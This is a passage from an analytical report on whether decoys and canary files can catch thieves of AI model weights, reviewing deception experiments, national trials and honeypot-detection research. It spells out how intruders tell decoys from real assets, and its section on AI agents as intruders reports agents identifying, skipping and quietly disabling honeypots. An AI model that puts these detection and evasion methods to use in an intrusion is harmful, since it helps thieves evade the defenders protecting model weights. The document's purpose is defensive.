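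*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) compared four groups of testers, who worked with or without decoys on the network, and with or without a written sentence warning that there might be deception on it. The 50 decoys answered a scan almost exactly like real machines, but nobody could break into them. The comparison covered 123 people, after the researchers removed 16 others, mostly because of faulty data collection or a late start.

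| | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits each reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines, on average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Testers who copied out valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

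EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows, and the researchers had deliberately left several machines open to it. They counted the alerts afterwards by running the recorded traffic through ordinary intrusion-detection software.

In the study, every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. This result is less impressive because alerts were easy to set off. A single packet, the smallest unit of network traffic, was enough, and attackers usually begin by scanning the whole network, where half the machines were fake. The first alert came after an average of 21 minutes in the group that had not been warned and 12 minutes in the group that had.

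That warning would still be useful to a company with decoy machines on its internal network, but a decoy checkpoint gives no warning until the intruder opens a file. Login attempts are more comparable to opening a file, because the tester, or an exploit the tester launched, had to go beyond scanning and try to get into a particular machine. Of the testers who had not been told about deception, 73 percent tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 37 percent of those who had been told. These are probably the study's most useful figures for anyone protecting weights, although trying to log in to a fake server is still quite different from reading a fake model file.

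The testers do not seem to have preferred decoys to real machines. Among commands that contained a machine's address, 52 percent contained a decoy's, about what one would expect if targets were chosen at random from 50 real machines and 50 decoys. The three-person team had attacked decoys far more often, probably because the decoys it faced looked weaker than the real machines around them.

Much of the protection in the Tularosa study came from spreading the testers' effort over more targets. The average number of real machines that each tester targeted fell from 32 without decoys to 23 with them, and the amount of data they sent to real machines fell by a quarter. Ferguson-Walter accepts that some of the delay came from having twice as many targets, and regards this as part of how decoys work. That is fair for a network of cheap virtual machines. A developer could also fill a weight store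 with fakes, but its own staff would then have to avoid them.

For weight theft, the most relevant measure is how many testers got files out. Without decoys, 13 of 63 did (21 percent), compared with 6 of 60 (10 percent) with decoys. If decoys had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5.5 percent of the time, which is just above the usual threshold of 5 percent, though the paper's discussion describes the reduction as significant. The result is still useful evidence, but it is weaker than the headline findings. The six who succeeded despite the decoys had also set off alerts, but no defenders were watching, so the experiment cannot show how many of them a security team would have stopped.

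Two other figures appear to be wrong. The paper gives 1.4 as the average number of successful exploits for everyone who faced decoys, which cannot be right if the two groups averaged 2.3 and 1.9. Ferguson-Walter writes in her later article that decoys cut EternalBlue successes by 65 percent, but the paper counts 330 successes among 62 testers without decoys and 200 among 58 with them, a fall of 35 percent per person. The article appears to give the level that remained, 65 percent, as the size of the fall. The paper reports no statistically significant difference in these counts.

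Testers who faced decoys reported fewer successful exploits, attacked fewer real machines and launched fewer detectable EternalBlue attacks on those machines. The shared direction of these results is more convincing than any single number. However, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues ran many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space, so readers cannot tell how many there were.

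### Whether to tell intruders about decoys

Decoys can work even when attackers expect them, though many defenders assume otherwise. In Tularosa, the testers who faced decoys and had been told to expect deception generally did worst. On average, they aimed Metasploit, a standard tool for launching exploits, at 3.4 decoys each, compared with 1.7 in the group that faced decoys without a warning. They also misidentified 45 percent more machines. Only a quarter of them tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 53 percent of the testers who had neither decoys nor a warning.

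Some testers looked for the deception instead of getting on with the task. One correctly identified some decoys but also mistook several real machines for fakes, and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when the attacker knows about them. The evidence supports this for slowing an attacker down but is less clear for catching one, because the warning halved the number of testers who tried to log in to a decoy. The researchers attribute this drop to the warned testers making less progress overall, and they see no sign of avoidance because the group kept setting off alerts all day. But most of those alerts came from scanning, which is hard to avoid while exploring a network, so the warned testers may have become more careful about what they logged in to. Their heavier use of Metasploit against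 decoys suggests otherwise, and the study does not settle whether the warning made them more careful.

Some testers were warned about decoys on a network that had none. They reported fewer successful exploits on average than testers who were not warned, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A few of the warned testers blamed the nonexistent decoys. One complained that the network "was filled with deception" and described a day spent on false leads.

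Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy for a bluff to work. On a real network, old software, odd settings and half-finished projects give a suspicious intruder plenty to misread, which may be why the three-person team never realised that the third exercise had no decoys. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only three people. A developer should not expect much protection from announcing decoys it has not planted.

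### Moonraker and altered commands

*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested a different kind of deception on a task closer to weight theft. Participants attacked a small network, where they had to copy a program to another machine, run it there, fetch the file it produced and send that file to an outside server. The 59 participants worked for a technology company and thought they were evaluating a training course. They watched a 90-minute video on attack methods and then had two and a half hours for the attack.

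For 29 of the participants, software called Moonraker intercepted certain commands and changed what they did:

1. The list of four target machines had a fake one at the top and another at the bottom.
2. Connecting to a fake machine appeared to work, but the next step then failed.
3. On a real machine, the first attempt to copy the program delivered a different program under the same name.
4. The program ran five minutes later than the participant had scheduled it.
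5. The file it produced arrived corrupted, and the participant had to notice this and copy it again.

Of the 30 participants with no deception, 63 percent completed the task. Roughly 30 percent of the deceived group did, judging by the study's test statistics. Excluding a built-in five-minute delay, those who succeeded despite the deception took 106 minutes on average, compared with 76 for those who succeeded without it. Seven more people in the deceived group sent a file out but missed steps needed to make it useful, and may have thought they had succeeded. Asked afterwards whether the system had tried to deceive them, only 41 percent of the deceived group said yes.

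Across the whole Moonraker study, 97 percent of participants started with the first or last machine on the list, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. The earlier formula for catching a thief assumed that thieves open checkpoints in random order. If weight thieves behave like Moonraker's participants, a developer could catch them more often than the formula predicts by giving decoys names that put them at the top and bottom of a listing. This would work only until thieves learned to expect it, and a thief looking for the newest model might sort by date instead.

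Moonraker's results do not transfer easily to a working AI developer. Nobody on the test network was doing legitimate work. At a real developer, a researcher whose files arrived corrupted would soon complain, so the developer could use such tricks only on decoy machines or against an account it already suspected. The participants could also use only certain commands, because other commands would have bypassed the deception, but a real intruder can bring their own tools. Engineers who copy very large files normally compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, which would reveal the corruption unless the deception altered the checksums too.

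The study also relied on inexperienced participants, 73 percent of whom had never done red-team work. Shade and colleagues found no link between experience and success, so inexperience is less likely to explain the difference between the groups. They still concluded that future studies should use experts.

Moonraker, like Tularosa, found that deception slowed people down and confused them, and Ferguson-Walter presents it as a replication of the effect of deception. It is a replication only in a loose sense, because it used different tricks on less experienced people. The two studies also shared authors. An independent group repeating Tularosa's design would provide much stronger support. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has since set up a programme called ReSCIND to develop defences that exploit attackers' psychological weaknesses, such as the tendency to persist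 with a failing plan.

### How well the experiments represent a weight thief

Time pressure probably made the decoys look more effective than they are. The Tularosa testers had one day for each network, while more than half of them said their usual jobs last a week or longer. People in a hurry scan widely and try whatever looks promising. The testers also faced no penalty for being noisy, and according to the paper, attackers who risk real consequences would probably behave differently. A spy who wants to stay inside an AI developer's network for a year has strong reason to touch as little as possible.

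Other features of the study may have made decoys look worse. The decoy machines were simple fakes that nobody could get into, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues argue that better ones would be harder to recognise and would waste more of an attacker's time. The study also had no defenders to act on the alerts, so a tester who set off an alarm in the first half hour could carry on all day. A competent security team might have disconnected them within hours. It is hard to say which of these biases is larger.

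None of the experiments measured false alarms in a working company. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect few, but could not test this because their network had no ordinary users, backup software or AI agents. Each group that faced decoys also triggered more than 12,000 alerts per tester on average. A real monitoring system would have to combine these into a few incidents before anyone could make sense of them.

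The experiments tested fake machines rather than decoy files. Ben Salem's work on decoy documents fills part of that gap, but her simulated intruders searched a personal computer rather than a guarded data store. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether a terabyte of model weights was worth copying.

The testers in the Tularosa study worked for US companies, not foreign intelligence services, and Ferguson-Walter says it is unknown how attackers from other cultures would differ. More than 70 percent of the testers usually worked in teams, but in the study they worked alone, without a colleague to question an odd-looking machine. Professional testers are about as close to real spies as researchers can get, but the results are still better evidence about competent intruders in general than about the best ones.

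The evidence is also getting old. The testers used the tools of 2017, and Ferguson-Walter warns that such data lose value as methods change. On the second day of Tularosa, each tester attacked a similar network under different conditions, partly to see whether encountering decoys once changes how people behave later. This matters for weight theft because a group that steals from one developer may well try another, but Ferguson-Walter was still analysing the second day's data in 2022.

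Finally, the researchers have a professional stake in deception. Ferguson-Walter leads the NSA research directorate's deception work, and the NSA's laboratory helped run both Tularosa and Moonraker. This is a smaller conflict of interest than selling decoys would be, and the researchers published results that did not support their ideas, such as the failure of the empty warning. But it is another reason to want an independent replication.

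### The British trials

In August 2024 the NCSC set out to learn what decoys achieve in real organisations. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, it wanted to know how well decoys reveal intruders who are already inside, how well they go on revealing new ones, and whether attackers change their behaviour when they know that a whole country uses decoys. Infosecurity Magazine lists the NCSC's minimum targets as 5,000 decoy systems on the British internet, 20,000 inside company networks, 200,000 in cloud services and two million honeytokens (canary tokens).

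The NCSC published the pilot's first findings in December 2025, in *Cyber deception trials*. By then, the pilot's 121 organisations and 14 suppliers had taken part in 10 product trials, in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key to*. Most of the organisations thought decoys could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of threat and learning about attackers.

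That is an opinion about usefulness. Neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine reports a detection rate, a number of breaches found or figures that answer any of the three questions. This is frustrating because the trials were set up to gather evidence, although the NCSC is open about the lack of outcome measures.

Detection is hard to measure because a lack of alerts doesn't show what share of intruders the decoys would catch, and ten product trials might include few real intrusions or none. The NCSC could have hired red teams to attack each organisation and recorded how often they touched a decoy, as the NSA's researchers did on their test networks. Another method would be to follow many organisations for years and record which breaches were discovered by other means. The planned two million tokens would make this second method more realistic, provided somebody also records the breaches that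 the tokens miss.

The NCSC found that organisations without a clear strategy end up with decoy tools that produce noise rather than insight, and that organisations have to keep adjusting their decoys as the network changes. Many organisations did not know where to start and wanted impartial advice. They also struggled to compare products because suppliers use the same words for different things, so the NCSC plans to standardise the vocabulary.

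The agency also warned that badly configured decoys can create openings for attackers. The risk is real for honeypots that run working software, because an intruder who takes one over may be able to use it to attack nearby machines. A fake checkpoint full of random numbers carries much less of this risk because it runs nothing. This is a good reason for developers new to decoys to start with fake files and keys.

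Only 10 percent of the organisations said publicly that they used decoys. The NCSC thinks the others may be missing a benefit, since some research suggests that attackers become less confident when they believe decoys are present. Tularosa partly supports this, but its testers received only one vague sentence of warning, and the three-person team escaped detection once it had the manual. A developer can probably announce that it uses decoys, as Anthropic has, without much risk, since a capable thief would suspect it anyway. It should keep the product, the locations and the actions that raise an alert secret. A warning may also make a thief less willing to open a suspicious file, so it isn't clear that announcing decoys helps to detect thieves.

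### The share of real breaches that decoys reveal

There does not seem to be an independent estimate of how often decoys reveal real breaches. Published successes, such as the one at Grafana Labs, show that decoys can work but not how often they do. A company has a reason to publicize a canary that caught an intruder. If its canaries did not trigger, it may never learn of the breach, or may prefer not to mention the canaries when it does. A success rate calculated from published cases would therefore be too high.

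SecurityHive's *3 Ways to Implement Deception Technology in 2025 as Part of Your*, a blog post by a company that sells decoys, claims that studies show a reduction of about 60 percent in dwell time, the period between a break-in and its discovery, but it cites none. Even if companies with decoys do find intruders that much sooner, the decoys may not be the cause, because companies that buy them may also have better monitoring and larger security teams. A fair comparison would have to assign decoys at random among similar companies or networks.

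Suppliers' descriptions of the British trials call for the same caution. In *Beyond the Perimeter*, a participating supplier calls the trials "impartial, real-world validation" of its approach. The trials found interest in decoys and practical obstacles to using them well, but they did not measure outcomes, so they could not show whether any product could catch intruders.

Researchers outside government have reached a similar view of the evidence. Kahlhofer and Krieger write in *Beyond Guesswork* (2026) that basic methods for measuring how well deception works "remain underdeveloped". In 2022, Ferguson-Walter complained that there was little public evidence for individual products and no standard test for comparing them. She blamed the customers as much as the suppliers, saying that companies do not publish such tests because buyers do not ask for them.

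Buyers have not been especially keen either. *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, by a practitioner who likes decoys, describes security teams treating them as an optional extra. In 2018 an analyst at the research firm Forrester attributed the lukewarm response to a decoy system being one more thing on the network to deal with. Larger companies later bought several of the leading suppliers and built decoys into broader products. Low demand is weak evidence about whether decoys catch people, since security teams also neglect measures that work. It does suggest that the effort of maintaining decoys puts many companies off, though a frontier developer with a large security team can handle that work more easily than most.

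Government agencies recommend decoys despite the missing figures. In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for operators of critical infrastructure and smaller security teams, summarised in Help Net Security's *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using* (2026). CISA mainly argues that many organisations cannot detect intruders who use valid credentials and the system's own administrative tools. The argument is sound and fits weight theft well, but the summary includes no detection rate.

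CISA advises teams to use tools they already own, place decoys where their existing detection is weakest, and keep the list of decoy locations outside the network the decoys protect. It treats honeypots for studying attackers as a later step, because they need isolated machines and skilled staff. It also recommends testing decoys with red teams. An AI developer would learn more about its own weight store from such tests than from the published experiments.

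## How an intruder can tell a decoy from the real thing

A decoy only has to look real until the intruder does something that raises the alarm. In Russinovich's phrase, it needs "indistinguishability at the attacker's observation budget", meaning that the attacker can't tell it from the real thing with the observations available to them. An intruder in a company network can usually make many observations that leave no trace, but can risk very few that set off an alert.

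A silent test gives a decoy away if its result is more common among decoys than among real files:

odds of a decoy after the test = odds before × (share of decoys with the sign / share of real files with the sign).

The intruder learns nothing from the silent tests if the ratio in brackets is 1 for each test and for all of them combined. Suppose a store holds eight real checkpoints and two decoys, and for months nobody has read either decoy or two of the real checkpoints. All of the decoys are unread, compared with 25 percent of the real checkpoints, so the ratio is 4. Seeing that a checkpoint is unread therefore raises the odds that it is a decoy from 2:8 to even. This is a poor way to identify decoys, but an intruder who would accept any of the models can avoid both decoys by skipping all four unread checkpoints. That fails only if the intruder wants one of the two real checkpoints they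 skipped.

The possible tests differ mainly in when they raise the alarm:

| Test | What the intruder asks | Alarm from a decoy checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Does a file like this belong here? | usually none |
| History | Does anyone use it? | usually none |
| Shared marks | Does it resemble known decoys? | none if the mark shows in a file listing |
| Behaviour | Does it respond like the real thing? | does not apply, because files do not respond |
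| Content | Do the numbers form a working model? | at the first read |

*SoK* (2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, similarly groups the signs that reveal a honeypot into three kinds: properties that don't match the machine it imitates, unrealistic output, and missing functions.

### Context and history

A directory listing shows the name, size, date and often the owner of each file. On many shared disks, listing a folder leaves no record. Cloud services can log it, but honest staff and software list folders all day, so an alarm on every listing would be useless. The developer could put the decoy in a folder of its own and watch only that folder. An intruder could then see the folder's name without setting off the alarm, but would risk setting it off by checking the sizes and dates of the files inside. Backup software would list the folder too, so a listing would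 be weaker evidence of an intruder than a read of the decoy file.

An intruder can also investigate a checkpoint without accessing its files. A real training run leaves launch scripts, progress graphs, bookings for AI chips and messages in the company chat, and an ordinary researcher's account may be enough to search all of them. A model that nobody has mentioned looks suspicious. Inventing months of records would be a lot of work, so the developer could instead take a real abandoned run, whose records are genuine, and replace its weights with the decoy files. The upload dates would be later than the run, but a move to new storage could explain that. The developer should pick a run that nobody is likely to revive, because a colleague who opened the decoy files would set off the alarm.

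Usage records may be more dangerous to the developer, because an intruder who can see which checkpoint the company's software loads every day doesn't need to work out which of the others are fake.

### Marks that honeypots share

Like free canary keys, many honeypots on the internet share marks that give them away, and researchers have measured how common this is.

In *Bitter Harvest*, Vetterl and Clayton (2018) studied nine honeypot programs that imitate websites and remote-login services. These programs mostly rely on ready-made software for basic communication, and that software responds to unusual messages slightly differently from a real server. For login services alone, the researchers sent more than 150 million test messages to 14 versions of real and fake software, then picked the message that produced the most distinctive replies. With one such message for each type of service, they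 scanned most of the internet and found 7,605 honeypots without logging in to any of them. Their method can be set so that the false alarm and miss rates are each about 1.8 percent.

Vetterl and Clayton call this a "class break", because fixing one reply leaves thousands of other differences. Many owners had not made even the easy fixes. A method published 44 months earlier could still recognise 546 of the 758 copies they found of Kippo, an older honeypot. For a follow-up, *Counting Outdated Honeypots* (2019), Vetterl, Clayton and Walden scanned the internet several times over a year and again found thousands of copies of the two most popular login honeypots.

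Morishita, Hoizumi and colleagues (2019) found even more honeypots with a simpler method in *Detect Me If You... Oh Wait. An Internet-Wide View of Self-Revealing Honeypots*. They looked for the standard replies that 14 free honeypot programs give when their owners leave the settings more or less unchanged. Using 20 such replies, they found 19,208 honeypots in 637 separately run networks. The same replies produced no false matches among thousands of popular websites, mail servers and file servers. One group of honeypots belonged to a well-known security centre that was using them to monitor attacks, so professionals also neglected the settings. Morishita and colleagues warn that such honeypots mostly attract less skilled attackers, which biases what defenders learn from them.

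Later studies reached similar results with other methods. In *Time-to-Lie*, Williams, Edwards and Gardiner (2024) examined over 8,000 devices that appeared to be industrial control systems and could readily identify many as honeypots from a number carried in ordinary network replies. According to *Rouxii*, Srinivasa et al. (2023) combined several stages of probing to recognise nine honeypot programs.

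Automatic recognition also makes mistakes. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, scores how likely each device is to be a honeypot. *WiP* cites a study of industrial honeypots in which only 70.3 percent of the devices that Shodan flagged were honeypots. In another study, researchers who knew the typical flaws of a fake fuel-tank gauge found 17 copies online, while Shodan's score picked out only 9.

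These results matter less inside a company network. On the internet, a test message carries almost no risk for an attacker, because honeypots there receive unwanted traffic all the time. Inside a network, any contact with a decoy can raise an alarm, so an intruder who tests a machine and learns that it is fake may also be detected. The studies also didn't measure how many attackers check for honeypots, only whether honeypots can be recognised.

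A decoy checkpoint is harder to tell from a real one if it sits on a real storage system, because the same software answers requests for both. A developer that follows RAND's example of a fake copy on a poorly secured server should therefore use a real server with weak settings rather than a program that imitates one. However, if one script made all the decoys, they may share an owner or upload hour, which an intruder can see in a file listing.

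### Opening and running the files

Because reading any part of a decoy file triggers the alarm, an intruder can't silently check whether the description file matches the size of the weights. The intruder may need to read only a few megabytes of the main files to see that the numbers are not trained weights.

Running the model is the most reliable test, but it requires all the files and many AI chips, so the thief will usually do it on their machines after the theft. A model trained to give false answers, like Russinovich's, would fool the thief for longer than random numbers would, because the thief cannot tell which answers are wrong without checking each critical detail against another source.

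An intruder who recognises a decoy after opening it will probably realise they have set off an alarm. They may leave or rush to copy whatever they can, so the security team should not assume an intruder who has touched a decoy will continue at the same pace.

### What people suspect

Many silent tests come down to a person looking at a list of names and deciding what seems wrong. Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Honeyquest* with a questionnaire that showed people the kinds of text an intruder sees while exploring a web application, such as directory listings and web server replies. Participants marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. The study counted 3,669 answers from 47 people, of whom 35 were security professionals and 12 were players of hacking competitions. Of the 174 displays, 71 contained traps, 23 contained real weaknesses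 and 80 contained neither.

| Type of display | Result |
|---|---|
| With a trap | 37% of answers attacked it, 15% recognised it |
| With a trap in the form of a planted file | 42% attacked it, 21% recognised it |
| With a real weakness | 44% attacked it |
| Harmless | 44% saw a weakness, 9% saw a trap |

The participants were not good at telling traps from harmless lines. They recognised a trap in 15 percent of the displays that had one and wrongly suspected one in 9 percent of the harmless displays. If half of all displays contained traps, only a little over 60 percent of their suspicions would be right. This comparison is slightly unfair to the participants because, in the harmless displays, a suspicion about any line counted against them. One harmless, empty file with an odd name was marked as a trap 22 times, so people seem to have reacted partly to strangeness.

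Traps also distracted people from real weaknesses. Participants were 22 percent less likely to mark a weakness when the same display also contained a trap. The researchers tested only five kinds of trap this way, and just two had a statistically significant effect individually.

The questionnaire probably made participants more suspicious than usual, since they knew that some displays contained traps. Some said afterwards that they had expected traps everywhere and preferred to mark too much. But half of the answers took 19 seconds or less, and participants could not look anything up. An intruder with weeks to search a developer's chat and code could use much better tests. The results are therefore most relevant to an intruder's first impression of a folder.

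### Decoys written by language models

Language models make it easier to create decoys that suit their surroundings, and the supplier Tracebit already uses one to name its decoys. One of the strategies Tracebit gives the model is to create something that looks as if it might be a honeypot. Cox says it is also useful to show a model its own suggestions in a new conversation, once with a hint about deception and once without, and ask it to assess them. This check is sensible and takes little effort, although a model may miss things that would bother a person. Cox reports no measurements of whether any of this fools intruders.

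Some newer systems create decoys while an attack is happening. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), AgentSnare adds fake files and services chosen to fit what an AI attacker has done so far, and AgentTrap gives the attacker fake replies that build on each other. Both aim to keep the attacker away from the real target. This has limited value against weight theft, because a developer who knows a session is hostile can disconnect it. A checkpoint that appears halfway through an intrusion may also look odd to an intruder who compares two listings of the same folder.

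Other honeypots use a language model to write replies as the attacker types. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue against this for honeypots that imitate AI services. A live model adds a varying delay that the attacker can easily measure. It also costs money to run, makes the results harder to reproduce and gives the attacker a real model to manipulate. Their honeypot, InferD, instead chooses from prepared replies, with 40 to 60 versions for each kind of text request, and changes small details each time.

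The argument about timing also works against InferD. A real model needs seconds to write an answer, and Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge that a reply within milliseconds immediately exposes a fake AI service, so they suggest adding realistic delays. An intruder can recognize a honeypot when it behaves differently from the system it imitates. A fake command line should answer almost at once, but a fake AI service needs some delay to be believable. The cost and safety arguments against a live model are therefore more convincing than the one about timing. Hammouchi and Lenzini did not test how often attackers notice either problem, but they say that *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for evaluating web honeypots run by language models, made timing measurable.

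An intruder can also expose InferD as a decoy by asking it a question with a checkable answer, since it cannot reason. The researchers accept this weakness so that InferD never runs anything an attacker sends.

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD on the internet for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. About 71 percent of the addresses sent only one request. Nobody used a planted credential. Hammouchi and Lenzini mainly blame the deployment, since they had not put the credentials where thieves would find them. They also note that capable attackers could have tested the service, recognised it as a decoy and left, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

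A decoy checkpoint has neither problem because it does not have to answer questions. This is another reason for a developer to prefer fake files to a fake model server.

### AI agents as intruders

An intruder may also be an AI agent, or a person who leaves most of the searching to one. According to *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), an ordinary attack script may keep attacking a fake machine once it has selected it, but an agent can notice signs of deception and decide that the machine is not worth more effort.

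Whether an AI agent recognizes a honeypot seems to depend heavily on its instructions. In *Rouxii*, three reasoning models controlled attacks on 11 network setups over 12 rounds, which produced 1,544 reports. The agents identified 19 percent of the honeypots without special instructions, and 97 percent when the prompt listed known signs of honeypots and explained what they meant. For honeypots that imitated industrial equipment, the figure rose from 11 to 97 percent. Agents with and without the added instructions collected nearly the same evidence, so the difference came from how the models interpreted it. Two other AI hacking tools, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, did about as badly as the agents without the added instructions.

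The 97 percent figure comes from a test in which the prompt described the flaws of well-known, free honeypot programs and the agents then faced programs of that kind. The result shows that an attacker can make an agent much better at recognising known products by adding text to its prompt, but not that the agent would recognise a decoy that a developer made itself. The agents also had to contact the honeypots to collect their evidence, which would normally raise an alarm inside a company.

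The same study found that an attacker who recognises a honeypot can sometimes disable it in such a way that it still passes simple availability checks. The security team's regular test touches therefore matter even when a machine appears to be online.

In a smaller example, Cox asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for help attacking several cloud resources, first without and then with a reminder that some might be honeypots. The reminder reversed the model's judgement. This was a single illustration by a supplier, with no repeated runs, but its result is consistent with *Rouxii*. Cox expects even unskilled attackers to add such reminders to their prompts, which is plausible because a reminder takes only one sentence.

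Agents without such instructions can be easy to trap. *Rouxii* describes an experiment in which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used fake credentials and endlessly looping tasks against AI attackers. They reported protecting all 11 of their practice machines. But attackers are already adapting. *Say Shibboleth* mentions work by Xie and colleagues on agents that can skip suspected honeypots.

None of these experiments showed an agent a fake model file. An agent that hasn't been warned about decoys would probably open a decoy checkpoint's description file, since coding agents tend to read whatever they can reach, but a warned agent might check only file listings and records elsewhere. An AI developer could test this by having its own models search a copy of its storage system hundreds of times, with and without a warning, and counting how often they open a decoy. This would cost far less than hiring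 human testers, but it would measure only how AI intruders behave.

### Attractive and suspicious decoys

A decoy has to be attractive enough for an intruder to open, but something very attractive may look like bait. The NSA's three-person red team, for example, avoided the easiest targets once it knew about decoys. *Honeyquest* provides the most direct evidence, because it recorded both reactions to the same planted files:

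| Planted file | Answers | Would attack it | Suspected a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| private-key.pem | 32 | 66% | at most 34% |
| backup.tar.gz | 38 | 61% | at most 39% |
| passwords.txt | 41 | 46% | 49% |
| SPAM_list.pdf | 58 | 17% | 21% |

The trade-off is real for passwords.txt, which tempted about as many people as it warned off. But suspicion did not simply rise with attractiveness. The private key was the most attractive file but not the most suspicious, and the spam list, the least attractive, still made about a fifth of people suspicious. People seem to distrust a name that advertises a secret, and to be less wary of something valuable that belongs on a normal computer. Kahlhofer and colleagues found that names containing "backup" or "config" drew fewer trap marks than those containing "key" or "password". Genuine command-history files received 151 attack marks and no trap marks, which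 supports the earlier suggestion to hide breadcrumbs there.

A trap can also be too well hidden to attract an attack. At most 14 percent of answers attacked the traps that imitated a logging address or a subtle programming flaw, and at most 3 percent recognised them as traps.

Each file in the table has only a few dozen answers behind it, so small differences are not meaningful. However, an earlier experiment by Nikiforakis and colleagues on public file-sharing sites gives the ranking some support. Real attackers tried to download a file of supposed card details most often (22 percent), followed by a customer list (9 percent) and the spam list (5 percent). The participants in *Honeyquest* ranked the three files in the same order, but with much higher shares of 51, 43 and 17 percent. A questionnaire may therefore be a good way to compare how tempting decoys are, but a poor way to predict how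 many intruders will touch them.

For model weights, this supports presenting the decoy as a backup rather than giving it a name that suggests it is secret, though nobody seems to have tested this with checkpoint names. A developer could test it in an afternoon by showing some of its engineers made-up file listings and asking which files they would open and which they would avoid. The engineers know the names of the company's real models, so they should be more suspicious than an intruder who has just arrived.

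## Whether state operators would avoid the traps

State operators, the hackers and teams who work for a government's intelligence or military service, are the thieves a frontier developer has most reason to fear. Sceptics argue that decoys won't catch these operators, who expect them and can learn which files are real from insiders, internal documents or long, quiet observation. On this view, the operators can then reach the weights through systems that already have permission to read them, and they have enough time and money to avoid touching anything else.

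If all these claims are true, decoys catch only careless thieves. State operators almost certainly expect decoys. The claim about permitted systems most weakens the case for decoys, because an operator who uses such a system doesn't have to recognise any. The claim that decoys take little effort to avoid is the weakest.

### Expecting decoys

Anthropic has said publicly that it intends to plant fake weights, so any intelligence service interested in its models presumably knows. Experienced operators also know what common honeypots look like. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) describes a test of thirteen reconnaissance commands on Cowrie, a free honeypot that imitates a computer's command line, and on a version improved with a language model. The ordinary version was recognisable as a fake because it didn't recognise common commands, a bug made it print raw placeholder text, and a network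 scanner crashed on first use. The improved version avoided all of these failures, but the test did not include anyone trying to expose it.

The best-equipped services seem to routinely inspect the computers they hack. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, including scripts that search a newly hacked computer for other hackers' malware. In 2018 researchers at CrySyS Lab in Budapest found that the scripts looked for traces of dozens of groups and sometimes warned the operator to pull back or ask for help.

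However, an operator who expects decoys still has to recognise them. The NSA's three-person red team knew about the decoys in its second exercise and could not pick them out. Ferguson-Walter reports that in the larger Tularosa experiment, few testers correctly identified a decoy in two days, and none seemed to use that knowledge to avoid other decoys. A state team would have much longer, and might be more suspicious than the testers, who on average scored higher than the general population on agreeableness, which includes a tendency to trust.

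### Learning which files are real

An insider could tell the operator where the traps are. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of weight security, argues that no head of a frontier developer has 50 employees they can be 98 percent sure wouldn't steal the weights. Even if each of 50 employees had only a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is almost two-thirds.

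Nevo was talking about access to the weights, but the same calculation works for a list of decoys. If each person has a 98 percent chance of keeping the list secret, the chance that at least one passes it on is 64 percent when 50 people know it and about 10 percent when five do. The 98 percent is only an illustration, but the calculation supports RAND's advice to keep most employees uninformed. At its fourth security level, RAND also wants developers to store documents about the weight security system securely and forbid staff to discuss the system outside secure locations.

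A short list of people who know about the decoys doesn't help if the spy works in security. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent who spied for Moscow, searched the FBI's own case database for signs that anyone suspected him. The FBI hid its investigation from him, moved him to a new job where it could watch him, and arrested him in 2001. An AI developer should keep its list of decoys out of the code, tickets and chat that many employees can search. It could also plant a fake list there and watch who opens it. A thief trying to avoid traps has more reason than most to open it, although curious employees probably would too.

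Operators can also learn by watching their targets. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told the USENIX Enigma conference in 2016 that his teams succeed by getting to know a network better than the people who designed and defend it. In February 2024 CISA and its partners described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group studied its targets' staff and networks before breaking in. It may also have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours to keep from triggering alerts.

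An operator who can see the usage records may not need a list of decoys, so hiding those records from ordinary accounts may protect the decoys better than hiding the list.

However, an intruder can see only what their current access allows, and they usually have to act to gain more. Joyce said his teams looked for passwords left in software and for administrators' credentials. Volt Typhoon repeatedly copied the Active Directory database, which contains users' scrambled passwords. A copy of that database would include any decoy accounts, and logging in to one would raise an alarm. A careful operator might use only accounts with a long history of logins, so a decoy account needs a believable history.

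### Using systems that may read the weights

In 2023, Chinese spies used one of Microsoft's signing keys to forge login tokens for email accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that the spies had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft's service treated them as legitimate users, so they could go directly to the mailboxes they wanted. They would not have triggered canary keys or honeypots on the State Department's network.

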